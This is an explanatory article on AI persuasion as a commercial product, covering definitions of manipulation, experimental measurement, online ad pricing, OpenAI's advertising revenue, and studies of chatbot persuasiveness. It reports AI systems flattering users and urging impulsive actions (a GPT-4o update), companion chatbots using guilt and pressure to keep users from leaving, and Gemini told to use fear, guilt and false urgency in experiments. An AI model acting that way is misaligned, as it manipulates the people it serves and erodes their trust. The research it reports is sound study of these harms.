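# AI persuasion as a commercial product: incentives, measurement, sale, reach and cost

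## Persuasion, advertising and language models: the background

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, intend or do through communication. Businesses have long paid for salespeople and advertising because both can change what people buy. Companies now sell a similar service through assistants, the general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that people talk to in ordinary language. Qiu and Mei (2026) report in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* that by May 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were all running advertisements alongside AI answers, while Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of them. The terms used to judge this business come mostly from philosophy, political science and marketing, and most of them are older than the technology.

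### What counts as persuasion

Suppose a commuter asks an assistant which headphones to buy for a noisy train. The assistant is informing the commuter if it only lists the prices, weights and battery lives of five pairs, and persuading if it recommends one pair and gives reasons.

In *Persuasion*, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) define a persuasive communication as a message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. They count the informative part of the message as persuasion too, so a true sentence about a pair of headphones' battery life is persuasion if it comes from the manufacturer but plain information if it comes from a disinterested friend. They exclude payment and force. A $20 voucher may well sell the headphones, but it isn't persuasion in this sense because it changes what the buyer pays.

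*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), treats persuasion as influence that a person could, at least in theory, resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, such as that a pair of headphones blocks more low-frequency noise than others at its price. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision. For example, a warning that only two pairs are left, and that people who hesitate usually regret it, exploits the common tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. The definitions depend on whether an output is likely to convince, so one can apply them without first settling whether a language model intends anything.

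Deception means planting a false belief, for instance that the battery lasts forty hours when it lasts twenty. El-Sayed and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation, though *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that one can also plausibly class manipulation as a special case of deception. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it takes away the real possibility of refusing, as when an assistant with access to the commuter's files threatens to delete them unless the order goes through. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also sets apart nudging, which rearranges the options, for instance by putting one pair at the top of the list.

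Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives clear cases that each of them misses. Manipulation is often concealed, and a test for hidden influence would catch a recommendation that someone has secretly paid for. But concealment is probably not necessary, since people commonly call nagging manipulative, and a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone hides nothing.

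The difficult case for a commercial assistant is an answer in which every sentence is true. Suppose an assistant truthfully says that a pair of headphones is comfortable and blocks noise but, because the maker paid, doesn't mention a cheaper pair that blocks more. According to the encyclopedia entry, merely selecting accurate information can be manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues also require transparent goals for rational persuasion, and an undisclosed payment clearly doesn't meet that condition. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice, since one conversation often mixes both.

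Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's ability to decide, from outcome harm, the damage done by the resulting belief or action. If false urgency pushes someone into buying a good pair of headphones, the buyer suffers process harm but not outcome harm. Honest argument can also lead to outcome harm, for example if neither side knows that the ear pads contain a material the buyer is allergic to.

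### Receiving and accepting a message

A message can't persuade someone who never encounters it. The political scientist John Zaller built this into the model of public opinion in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, in which people first receive a message, then accept or reject it. Receiving a message means being exposed to it and comprehending it, according to the wording that Magazinnik reproduces in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, a set of MIT lecture slides. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) traces the two-step model to earlier work, including a 1968 study by the psychologist William McGuire.

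In the second step of Zaller's account, people resist messages that clash with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. The same applies to shopping. Someone who has sworn off an electronics group will still accept a recommendation for its headphones if the brand name doesn't reveal the owner. People who follow a subject closely therefore receive more messages about it but are also better equipped to reject them.

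The number of people a message persuades is the number who read it multiplied by the share of those readers who accept it. If 30 percent of a thousand commuters read a recommendation and 10 percent of those readers accept it, it persuades 30 people. Doubling either percentage raises that to 60. Even a far more convincing message persuades few people if hardly anyone sees it.

People can accept a message without acting on it. Zaller's model explains the opinions people state in surveys, and in the 2012 essay Zaller conceded that voters often repeat their party's line without giving it much weight when they vote. Likewise, a commuter may agree that a pair of headphones is excellent but not buy them.

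### Treatment effects and percentage points

To learn what a message changed, a researcher has to know what people would have done without it. Suppose 10,000 commuters ask about headphones, and the researcher randomly assigns 5,000 of them to an assistant that recommends a certain pair and the other 5,000 to one that does not mention it. In the first group, 600 people (12 percent) buy the pair, compared with 500 (10 percent) in the second. The treatment effect, the average difference in outcome between people randomly given a message and people not given it, is 2 percentage points.

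A difference in percentage points is one percentage minus the other. The maker could also truthfully report that the recommendation raised sales by 20 percent, because 600 is a fifth more than 500. Both figures describe the same hundred extra buyers. As far as anyone can tell, the other 500 buyers in the first group would have bought the headphones anyway. We can infer this because the coin toss makes the groups alike on average in income, taste and everything else. The groups also need to be large. If each had held fifty people, a result of six buyers against five could easily have been due to chance.

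*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a political experiment of this kind with 5,198 participants. Some watched an unrelated video as a placebo, some watched a teacher argue that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and some discussed the question with a chatbot instructed to argue the same side. The video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points over the placebo. Because the experiment delivered the message to its participants, this figure measures acceptance, the second of Zaller's steps, but not reception, the first.

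Outside the laboratory, a campaign can lose most of its effect by failing to reach people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report a field experiment from a 1998 election in New Haven, in which the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green sent canvassers to randomly chosen households to urge people to vote. Turnout rose from 44.8 to 47.2 percent, or 2.4 points, but the canvassers reached only 27 percent of the households. If the visits had no effect on the rest, they raised turnout among those they reached by 2.4 divided by 0.27, or nearly 9 points. Many of those people would have voted anyway, so the visits persuaded about 16 percent of those who would not have.

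Qiu and Mei apply the same logic to the assistant's own answer. They write commercial influence as

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where x is a product, u the user's preferences, c the context and π a commercial intervention, such as an instruction to favour a sponsor. The first term is the chance that the product comes out as the recommendation with the intervention in place, and the second is the chance without it. If the assistant would have recommended the sponsor's headphones in 8 of 100 such conversations and now does so in 30, the influence is 22 percentage points. The formula is silent on whether those users are better served, and Qiu and Mei accept that some commercial influence helps people find what they want.

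### How sellers bought persuasion before AI

The oldest way to buy persuasion is to hire a person. A salesperson or canvasser can listen, answer objections and change approach, but the employer pays by the hour, even when there is no one to talk to. If a shop pays $20 an hour to a salesperson who speaks with eight customers an hour, each conversation costs $2.50.

Advertising reaches more people than canvassing, but without a conversation. In the New Haven experiment, mailed cards with the same appeal persuaded about 1 percent of the people still open to persuasion, while canvassers persuaded 16 percent. The figure for mail is probably too low, because DellaVigna and Gentzkow assumed that everyone had read a message when they could not observe who had. Even so, the gap gives an idea of how much more persuasive a personal visit was.

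Scholars have long disagreed about how strongly ordinary advertising works. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it the manipulation of consumer desire. The philosopher Robert Arrington answered that it very seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips assembled a large body of evidence that critics vastly overestimate its power. The experiments that DellaVigna and Gentzkow survey tend to support the sceptics. Two large reviews of these experiments found that many advertisements had no detectable effect on sales. Some of the older experiments were poorly controlled, but the most likely errors would have made advertising look more effective than it was.

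Online advertisers mainly pay per thousand impressions, per click or per conversion. An impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person, and a conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a sign-up. Google's *Media purchase options on the Display Network* recommends paying for impressions to make a brand known and paying for clicks to bring visitors to a website. Advertisers who pay per conversion name the amount they will pay for each one, as Google's *Understanding bidding basics* describes.

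Two rates convert one price into another: the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by impressions, and the share of clicks that end in a purchase. Take $60 per thousand impressions. That was the default maximum bid for advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT Ads Manager to all US businesses with CPC bidding*. A headphone maker that buys 10,000 impressions at this price spends $600. The remaining numbers are invented:

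| Stage | Rate | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | | 10,000 | $0.06 |
| Clicks | 1.5% of impressions | 150 | $4 |
| Purchases | 10% of clicks | 15 | $40 |

The $4 is within the $3 to $5 range that OpenAI suggested for a starting maximum bid per click. At these click and purchase rates, the maker should be indifferent between paying $60 per thousand impressions, $4 per click and $40 per purchase. The pricing method determines who loses if the rates turn out lower than expected. An advertiser that pays for impressions bears the loss if nobody clicks, while a platform that charges only for purchases earns nothing for its ad space if nobody buys. A platform can also charge for a different action from the one its system optimizes for. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes campaigns that seek out likely buyers but charge by the click.

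None of these is a price for persuasion itself. If ten of the fifteen buyers would have bought the headphones without the advertisement, it caused only five sales, at $120 each. Advertisers estimate how many sales an advertisement caused with lift tests, which withhold it from a randomly chosen group. The cost per persuaded person is the cost of one exposure divided by its treatment effect.

### How a developer shapes a language model

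AI assistants run on language models, programs that generate text a word or part of a word at a time. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which teaches it grammar, facts and many styles, including that of sales pitches. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write responses to a prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers commonly automate the scoring with a second model, called a reward model.

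The developer decides what earns a high score. OpenAI says its criteria include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight it gives each one affects how the finished model behaves. The training procedure requires only a number, so it would run the same way if that number recorded whether a user clicked on a product or bought it.

Rewards can also produce behaviour that developers did not intend. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release, and judged that the user ratings, combined with other changes, had probably amplified the problem.

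A reward applied in one setting can change a model's behavior in others. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI unknowingly gave high scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, and that such metaphors also became more common in responses without the personality. A reward for selling headphones might not spread in the same way, but a developer could not assume that it would affect only conversations about shopping.

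### What assistants combine

An AI assistant can reach millions of people, as an advertisement does, and answer each person's questions, as a salesperson does. If a commuter objects that a pair of headphones looks heavy, the assistant can address the weight in its next message. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that the same responsiveness lets an assistant adjust its manipulation to the user in real time, and that over a long interaction it can influence the user in steps too small to notice.

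An additional conversation also costs far less with a chatbot than with a salesperson. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, the chatbot typically wrote 258 words per conversation. Producing that much text requires a little computing and no wages, and the operator can run many conversations at once.

A single operator also controls all of an assistant's conversations. A shop that wants its staff to push particular headphones must persuade or pay them, and some will refuse or tell the customer. The company behind an assistant can change every conversation by changing the model or its instructions once, as OpenAI did with its flattering update, which took two days to roll out. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that the vast majority of these conversations are never reviewed, so a change in how an assistant sells could go unnoticed for longer than a change in what shop staff say.

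Political campaigns spend heavily just to get voters' attention, as Chen and colleagues stress. Someone with a persuasive chatbot but no existing audience would have to do the same, even if the chatbot's messages were cheap to produce. The owner of a popular assistant has an advantage because users already come to it to ask what to buy.

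## Why AI companies can profit from persuasive output

When people ask an assistant what to buy, the company that runs it can earn money from the answer by selling advertising, charging a subscription, taking a commission or renting the model to a seller. Each of these rewards a somewhat different kind of persuasion.

### Advertising revenue as a product

An assistant's yearly advertising revenue is the product of five numbers:

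revenue = users × conversations per user × ads per conversation × chance of a click × price per click

Suppose 100 million people each have 200 conversations a year, and one conversation in ten shows an ad, for a total of 2 billion impressions. If 1.5 percent of those impressions lead to a click and advertisers pay $4 per click, the company earns $120 million a year, or $1.20 per user. For a platform that charges per sale, the same calculation would use the chance of a sale and the price per sale instead of the click rate and the price per click.

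Persuasion can raise all five factors in an assistant's ad revenue. An ad gets more clicks if it makes headphones sound appealing, and it might also get more if the answer above it leaves the reader eager to buy. Advertisers will pay more per click when more clicks end in purchases. If the share of clicks that end in a sale rises from 10 to 12 percent, a headphone maker willing to spend $40 per sale can pay $4.80 per click instead of $4. An assistant that steers a chat about back pain towards office chairs creates room for an ad where there was none. Persuading people to come back raises the number of conversations, and persuading them not to quit the assistant keeps up the number of users.

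Revenue is the product of the five factors, so a 10 percent gain in each raises it by 61 percent. But if pushier output raises the click rate by a fifth and drives away a fifth of the users, revenue falls by 4 percent.

Good advice can raise the same numbers as manipulation. Someone who is recommended the right headphones may well click, buy and come back, and the company earns as much as it would have by manipulating them.

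### Subscriptions and the cost of saying goodbye

A subscriber with a 10 percent chance of cancelling each month pays for ten months on average. ChatGPT's Go plan cost $8 a month at the start of 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*), so such a subscriber would bring in an average of $80. If the company lowered the monthly chance to 8 percent, the average would rise to 12.5 months and $100. A company that sells subscriptions therefore profits from persuading subscribers to stay and free users to start paying. Longer conversations don't by themselves increase its profit, because each extra message adds computing costs while the fee stays the same. An advertising business gains from heavy use as long as the ads earn more than the messages cost.

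The best-known evidence that AI products use persuasion to keep users comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots that play a friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, examined how six of the most downloaded apps replied to 1,200 farewells. In 37 percent of cases, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving. It protested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, made the user feel guilty, or wrote as if the user needed permission to go. One of the six apps, Flourish, did none of this, so companion apps do not have to behave this way.

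The researchers then ran experiments in which about 3,300 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot and said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either one of these tactics or a plain farewell, chosen at random. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, a multiple that is large partly because people who get a plain farewell have little reason to write more. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, accounted for the extra engagement.

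In the final experiment, the tactics also made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to abandon the app and more likely to speak badly of it. These reactions were strongest when the wording was needy or coercive. In terms of the revenue formula, the apps were raising conversations per user at some risk of losing users. The experiment measured intentions to leave, not actual cancellations, so it doesn't show whether a manipulative goodbye makes or loses money over a year.

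### Commissions and business customers

A commission ties the company's income to the sale. At 3 percent, a $150 pair of headphones earns the company $4.50 and a $300 pair earns it $9, so it gains by persuading a buyer to choose the more expensive pair, even if they had already decided to buy headphones. If returns cancel the commission, the company also has a reason to avoid sales that people regret, but only if they regret them enough to send the product back.

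Qiu and Mei report that OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity had all built checkouts for their assistants by May 2026. They also cite a twelve-month analysis of 973 shopping sites, in which visitors from unpaid ChatGPT referrals bought more often and brought in more revenue per visit than visitors from paid social media ads. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because a person who asks an assistant to compare headphones is closer to buying than one who scrolls past a headphone ad. The analysis therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the assistant's words.

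A developer can also profit from persuasion without selling anything to the public. Suppose a shop runs a sales agent on a rented language model and holds 100,000 conversations a month. One model makes a sale in 3 percent of them, and another in 3.5 percent. At a profit of $30 per sale, the more persuasive model is worth an extra $15,000 a month to the shop, or 15 cents a conversation. Its developer can charge more for it, or keep the price the same and win the contract. Customers who compare sales figures will pick the more persuasive model even if nobody at the developer wanted to make it pushier.

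Developers could also charge for results. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, has named outcome-based pricing as a future source of revenue in areas such as drug development and energy, according to heise's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*. If a developer priced a sales agent this way, it would in effect earn a commission on sales.

### OpenAI's turn to advertising

OpenAI came to advertising reluctantly. According to Digiday's *From hatred to hiring*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at Harvard in May 2024 that ads combined with AI were "uniquely unsettling" and called advertising a last resort. That December, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had no active plans for ads. At the time, OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $4 billion and expected to burn $5 billion in cash.

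OpenAI's internal forecasts, leaked in April 2025, included $1 billion in revenue from "free user monetization" in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029. A month later the company hired Fidji Simo, who had led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed. By July Altman said he was "not totally against" ads. In August Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, still said the product worked because no other stakeholder stood between the user and the best answer.

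On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on free accounts and the Go plan. Goldman reports that the $20 and $200 monthly plans and the business version would stay ad-free, and that a person close to the company expected revenue in the "low billions" that year. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI's CFO, Friar, defended the decision at Davos as a way of reaching people who can't pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). The columnist Parmy Olson saw financial pressure behind the decision. Her *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (2026) put the cash OpenAI had burned in 2025 at about $8 billion. The two explanations are compatible, since free users cost money to serve and ads are a way to recover it.

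The business then grew quickly. The March figure below comes from EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* and the August figure from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Friar gave the last two figures at an industry event in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Annualised ad revenue | Revenue per week at that pace |
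|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | $2 million |
| 31 August | $1 billion | $19 million |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion | $38 million |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion | $58 million |

The $3 billion figure also appears in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24 that covers a *Wall Street Journal* report on OpenAI's finances and describes the company's plans to expand ChatGPT's ads. In both accounts the figure comes from OpenAI, which has not published the underlying sales.

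### What an annualised rate leaves out

An annualised rate, or run rate, is what a company would earn in a year at its current pace. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* points out that it isn't much help when revenue fluctuates over the year, as advertising revenue does because shops spend heavily before the holidays. If Friar's figure describes a single week, the increase from $2 billion to $3 billion is about $19 million of extra revenue from one of the busiest shopping weeks of the year, and it could be reversed in a slow January.

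Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) described the March figure as more than $100 million earned in six weeks, but the figure was an annualised pace. At $100 million a year, OpenAI would earn less than $12 million in six weeks.

The difference also matters when judging OpenAI's targets. The company has told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026, a source familiar with the presentations told Axios (2026). If the pace of ad revenue rose steadily between the dates in the table and stayed at $3 billion through December, ads would bring in only about $0.9 billion over the calendar year. Even if the pace had jumped to each new level immediately after the previous reading, the total would be about $1.2 billion. OpenAI will therefore almost certainly miss the target if it meant money received in 2026, even though a $3 billion pace is above $2.5 billion.

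### Costs and targets

OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *Journal* reporting cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). That was about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. At its pace after Cyber Monday, advertising would bring in $3 billion a year, or 6 percent of that revenue. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations in the latest quarter, eighteen times what ads would bring in over three months at that pace.

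박 puts OpenAI's computing commitments at roughly $750 billion through the end of the decade, and its cash at more than $130 billion at the end of September. With that much cash, the company isn't about to run out of money, but it needs new revenue, and investors want to know where it will come from. When Forlini (2026) asked about the reported slowdown in its revenue growth for *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, OpenAI pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses.

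OpenAI has told investors that ads will bring in $100 billion by 2030, Axios reports. The advertising group WPP Media forecasts the same sum for all generative AI ads worldwide, so OpenAI would need the entire market, including Google's share, unless the market outgrows the forecast. OpenAI's ad revenue would have to grow 2.4-fold every year to go from $3 billion to $100 billion in four years.

New users can't supply most of that growth. ChatGPT already has more than a billion weekly users, so revenue at the present pace is roughly $3 a year per user. With twice as many users, OpenAI would still need about $50 a year from each to reach the target. The rest of the growth would have to come from more conversations, more ads in each, more clicks and higher prices. Persuasive output can increase all of these, but OpenAI could also increase them in other ways, such as matching ads to conversations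 more accurately or showing more ads.

### Trust as the asset

These incentives may not lead to manipulative assistants, mainly because people use an assistant because they trust it, and a company that abuses that trust may lose them. OpenAI calls protecting that trust its "North Star" and says that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers. Qiu and Mei likewise argue that platforms able to identify the commercial influence in their own systems will be better able to keep their users.

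OpenAI's accounts support this argument for now. If ads bring in $3 billion and everything else $47 billion, letting sponsors influence the answers might raise ad revenue by half, or $1.5 billion. The company would lose more than it gained if the resulting distrust reduced its other revenue by more than 3.2 percent. Subscribers and businesses pay for answers that help them, and a programmer who pays $200 a month is unlikely to tolerate a sales pitch.

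Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. It has promised not to show sponsored links beside users' conversations with Claude, let advertisers influence Claude's responses, or have Claude include unrequested third-party product placements. This removes one motive to persuade, but Anthropic still earns more when subscribers stay, and it sells access to its models to businesses that may use them to sell. It also gives up less than OpenAI would, because its strength is in sales to businesses, a market Landymore says it dominates.

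### Where the trust argument fails

Users can punish a company for steering them only if they notice it. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that people without access to a model's training data can't check whether its answers favour one product over another. Experiments that Qiu and Mei cite suggest that many people overlook even an ad written into the answer. If steering earns an extra $3 a year per user and each user who leaves costs the company $30, steering is profitable as long as fewer than about one user in ten notices and leaves.

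However, a leaked document or a well-designed outside test could alert all users at once, and a company with a billion users attracts many testers. It is uncertain whether this risk would be enough to deter a company. The Center cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Facebook kept allowing fraudulent and harmful ads after learning of the damage. Facebook's owner is still one of the world's largest sellers of ads.

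Companies also have more to gain from persuasive output as their advertising revenue grows. The Daily Upside cites an OpenAI forecast of $280 billion in total revenue for 2030. If $100 billion of that came from ads, raising ad revenue by half would add $50 billion, and total revenue would still rise unless the company lost about 28 percent of its other revenue. OpenAI also shows no ads on its more expensive plans, so it could in principle use more persuasion on free users without making the product worse for the people who pay most.

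Competition can push an AI company to adopt ads or to delay them. A company that accepts ads can offer a better free product than a rival that has to recover its costs from subscriptions, and may draw away the rival's users. But when competitors put pressure on OpenAI in December 2025, Altman declared a "Red Alert" and postponed the advertising work, heise reports. OpenAI announced its ad test the following month. Holding back from ads is probably easiest for a company with ample income from elsewhere. Google, whose advertising business brings in about $265 billion a year, said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app.

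### Motive and evidence

None of this proves that a developer has made its assistant more persuasive to earn more. Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented system, as of May 2026, in which advertisers openly bid to insert sponsored content into an assistant's answers. OpenAI's revenue is evidence that advertisers pay to appear in ChatGPT, but they would also pay for ads clearly separate from its answers. Its plan to let businesses reach users in "more native ways" creates more opportunity for persuasion, but a company can build an interactive ad without changing the assistant's own advice.

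The evidence on companion apps comes closer, because researchers observed the manipulative messages directly. But the audit recorded only what the chatbots wrote, not how developers trained them. Developers may have rewarded clinging replies, or the models may have learned them from human writing about lovers and friends. To show that a company acted on the motive, an investigator would need its instructions to the model, its training criteria or internal messages about the results. A developer that sees such replies keep people talking and leaves them in place has also made a commercial choice, but the training criteria would not show it.

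## How persuasiveness is measured, and what raises it

A company that wants to make its assistant more persuasive, or to check that it hasn't done so by accident, first has to measure persuasiveness. Researchers mostly do this with survey experiments, in which people state an opinion, talk to a chatbot and state their opinion again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three very large experiments of this kind. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

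### A standard experiment

Participants signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each passed a short writing test and then received a political statement picked at random. They rated their agreement on three questions scored from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. A computer then randomly assigned most of them to talk with a chatbot that either argued for a particular position on the statement or, as a control, discussed something unrelated, such as dogs, working from home or iPhones. Everyone then answered the three questions again.

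The change in one person's answers is not the treatment effect. Suppose the statement is that the government should build more railways, and people who hear the case for it move from 45 to 57 on average. If people who chat about dogs move from 45 to 47, perhaps because explaining their view made them reconsider it, the arguments account for only 10 of the 12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the effect with a regression, which in simplified form is

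opinion after = a + τ × treated + b × opinion before

Here "treated" is 1 for people in the persuasive conversation and 0 for people in the control conversation, and τ is the treatment effect. Random assignment already makes the comparison fair. Including the earlier opinion makes the estimate more precise, because it strongly predicts a person's final opinion.

The result is in points on an opinion scale, not percentage points of buyers or voters. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100 and the rest didn't change.

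People who drop out can bias the comparison, because those who find the chatbot annoying may be the most likely to leave. In the first study, 11 percent of those assigned to the smallest model never gave a final answer, compared with 3 percent of the control group. The main results held when the researchers repeated their analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind.

Participants in the first study answered the same questions again a month later. A conversation with GPT-4o had moved opinion by 8.8 points on the day, and 3.2 points remained. Reading a 200-word message from the same model had moved opinion by 6.1 points, and 3.0 remained. The conversation was clearly more persuasive at first, but its lead had almost disappeared after a month. That lead is therefore most valuable to a seller whose customers buy immediately.

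Researchers needed a large sample to establish even the immediate advantage of conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found in smaller studies that an interactive exchange was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### Ratings, opinions and actions

Asking people how persuasive they find a message is quicker than measuring whether it changes their minds. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a study in which people rated AI-written messages as more effective than messages from doctors and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the survey treats such ratings only as proxies, because a message can score well without changing anyone's attitude. For example, someone who already owns a pair of headphones may call an advertisement for them excellent without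 buying another pair. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* similarly notes that people often like the messages that persuade them, but that making a message more likeable does not necessarily make it more persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected ratings, opinions and actions in the same nine experiments, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side but was instructed not to deceive. The rest talked to Gemini when it had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative techniques.

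Participants could then back their opinion with money from the bonus they expected for taking part. They could donate to a campaign group, stake it on their chosen mix of funds, or give some of it up for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards. The percentages below come from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot.

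| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked bonus on funds | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Helpfulness ratings only partly matched how persuasive Gemini was. When it was given only a goal, participants rated its helpfulness 4.25 out of 5 on policy and 3.90 on finance, but its persuasive advantage over the cards was much larger on finance. Both its rating and its persuasiveness were lowest on supplements.

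Measures of behaviour show how much of a change in opinion carries over into action. On policy, the share of opponents won over was 14 percentage points higher for Gemini with a goal than for the cards, but donations rose by less than 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. People can report a new opinion without spending anything, so a company that measured only opinions could badly overestimate its sales. Even the behavioural measures involved small sums. American participants had a $3 bonus in the policy task and could invest only an extra $1.

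Gemini produced almost no extra sales in the supplement task, the one most like shopping. The researchers suggest two reasons. The cards in that task looked like reviews from people who had tried the product, which readers may have found especially convincing. Gemini's safety rules on health may also have made it less engaging, and participants did find it repetitive. An assistant without those restrictions might have done better.

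Results also varied by country, with India usually differing from Britain and the United States. A developer that tests an assistant in one market can't assume the same result in another.

### Manipulative messages and simulated people

Akbulut and colleagues also had a second language model count how often Gemini used eight manipulative techniques in the conversations about policy. The techniques included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies when its instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when they gave it only a goal.

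The extra manipulation added little persuasion on policy or finance, although it did help with supplements. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those that disparaged other groups tended to change more. These are correlations, and Gemini may have used guilt when a participant was already resisting. Still, a developer can't infer how persuasive a model is from how often it manipulates. A test that recorded only changes of opinion would also miss the process harm of failed manipulation.

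The count is uncertain. The judging model's verdicts matched those of outside experts about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but matched those of ordinary human raters only 57 percent of the time on a harder set that deliberately included borderline cases.

Some tests use no human participants. Akbulut and colleagues mention DarkBench, which tests for manipulative design patterns in single replies, and PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. Developers can also have a second language model play the user, which is cheaper than recruiting people and exposes nobody to manipulation. The DeepMind team varied its simulated users' expertise and resistance to suggestion, setting each to high or low.

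Gemini used manipulative techniques on these simulated users much more often than it had on people. The techniques appeared in 64.5 percent of replies when the instructions called for them and in 22.3 percent when Gemini was given only a goal. The researchers think the gap probably arose because simulated users behave differently from real ones. They also say that simulation let them prompt Gemini more aggressively than was acceptable with people, so the instructions may explain part of the gap. Simulated conversations can show what a model will write, but testing whether it persuades people requires human participants.

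### What made chatbots more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues between December 2024 and May 2025 to learn which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. They collected more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for *Nature* by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the number of participants at nearly 77,000, but that figure counts people once for each study they joined. There were 42,357 different participants, all adults in Britain.

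The table gives the average effect of each change, in points on the opinion scale, next to the effect without it.

| Change | Extra persuasion | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 (predicted) | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | about 9 |
| Reward model choosing replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
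| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

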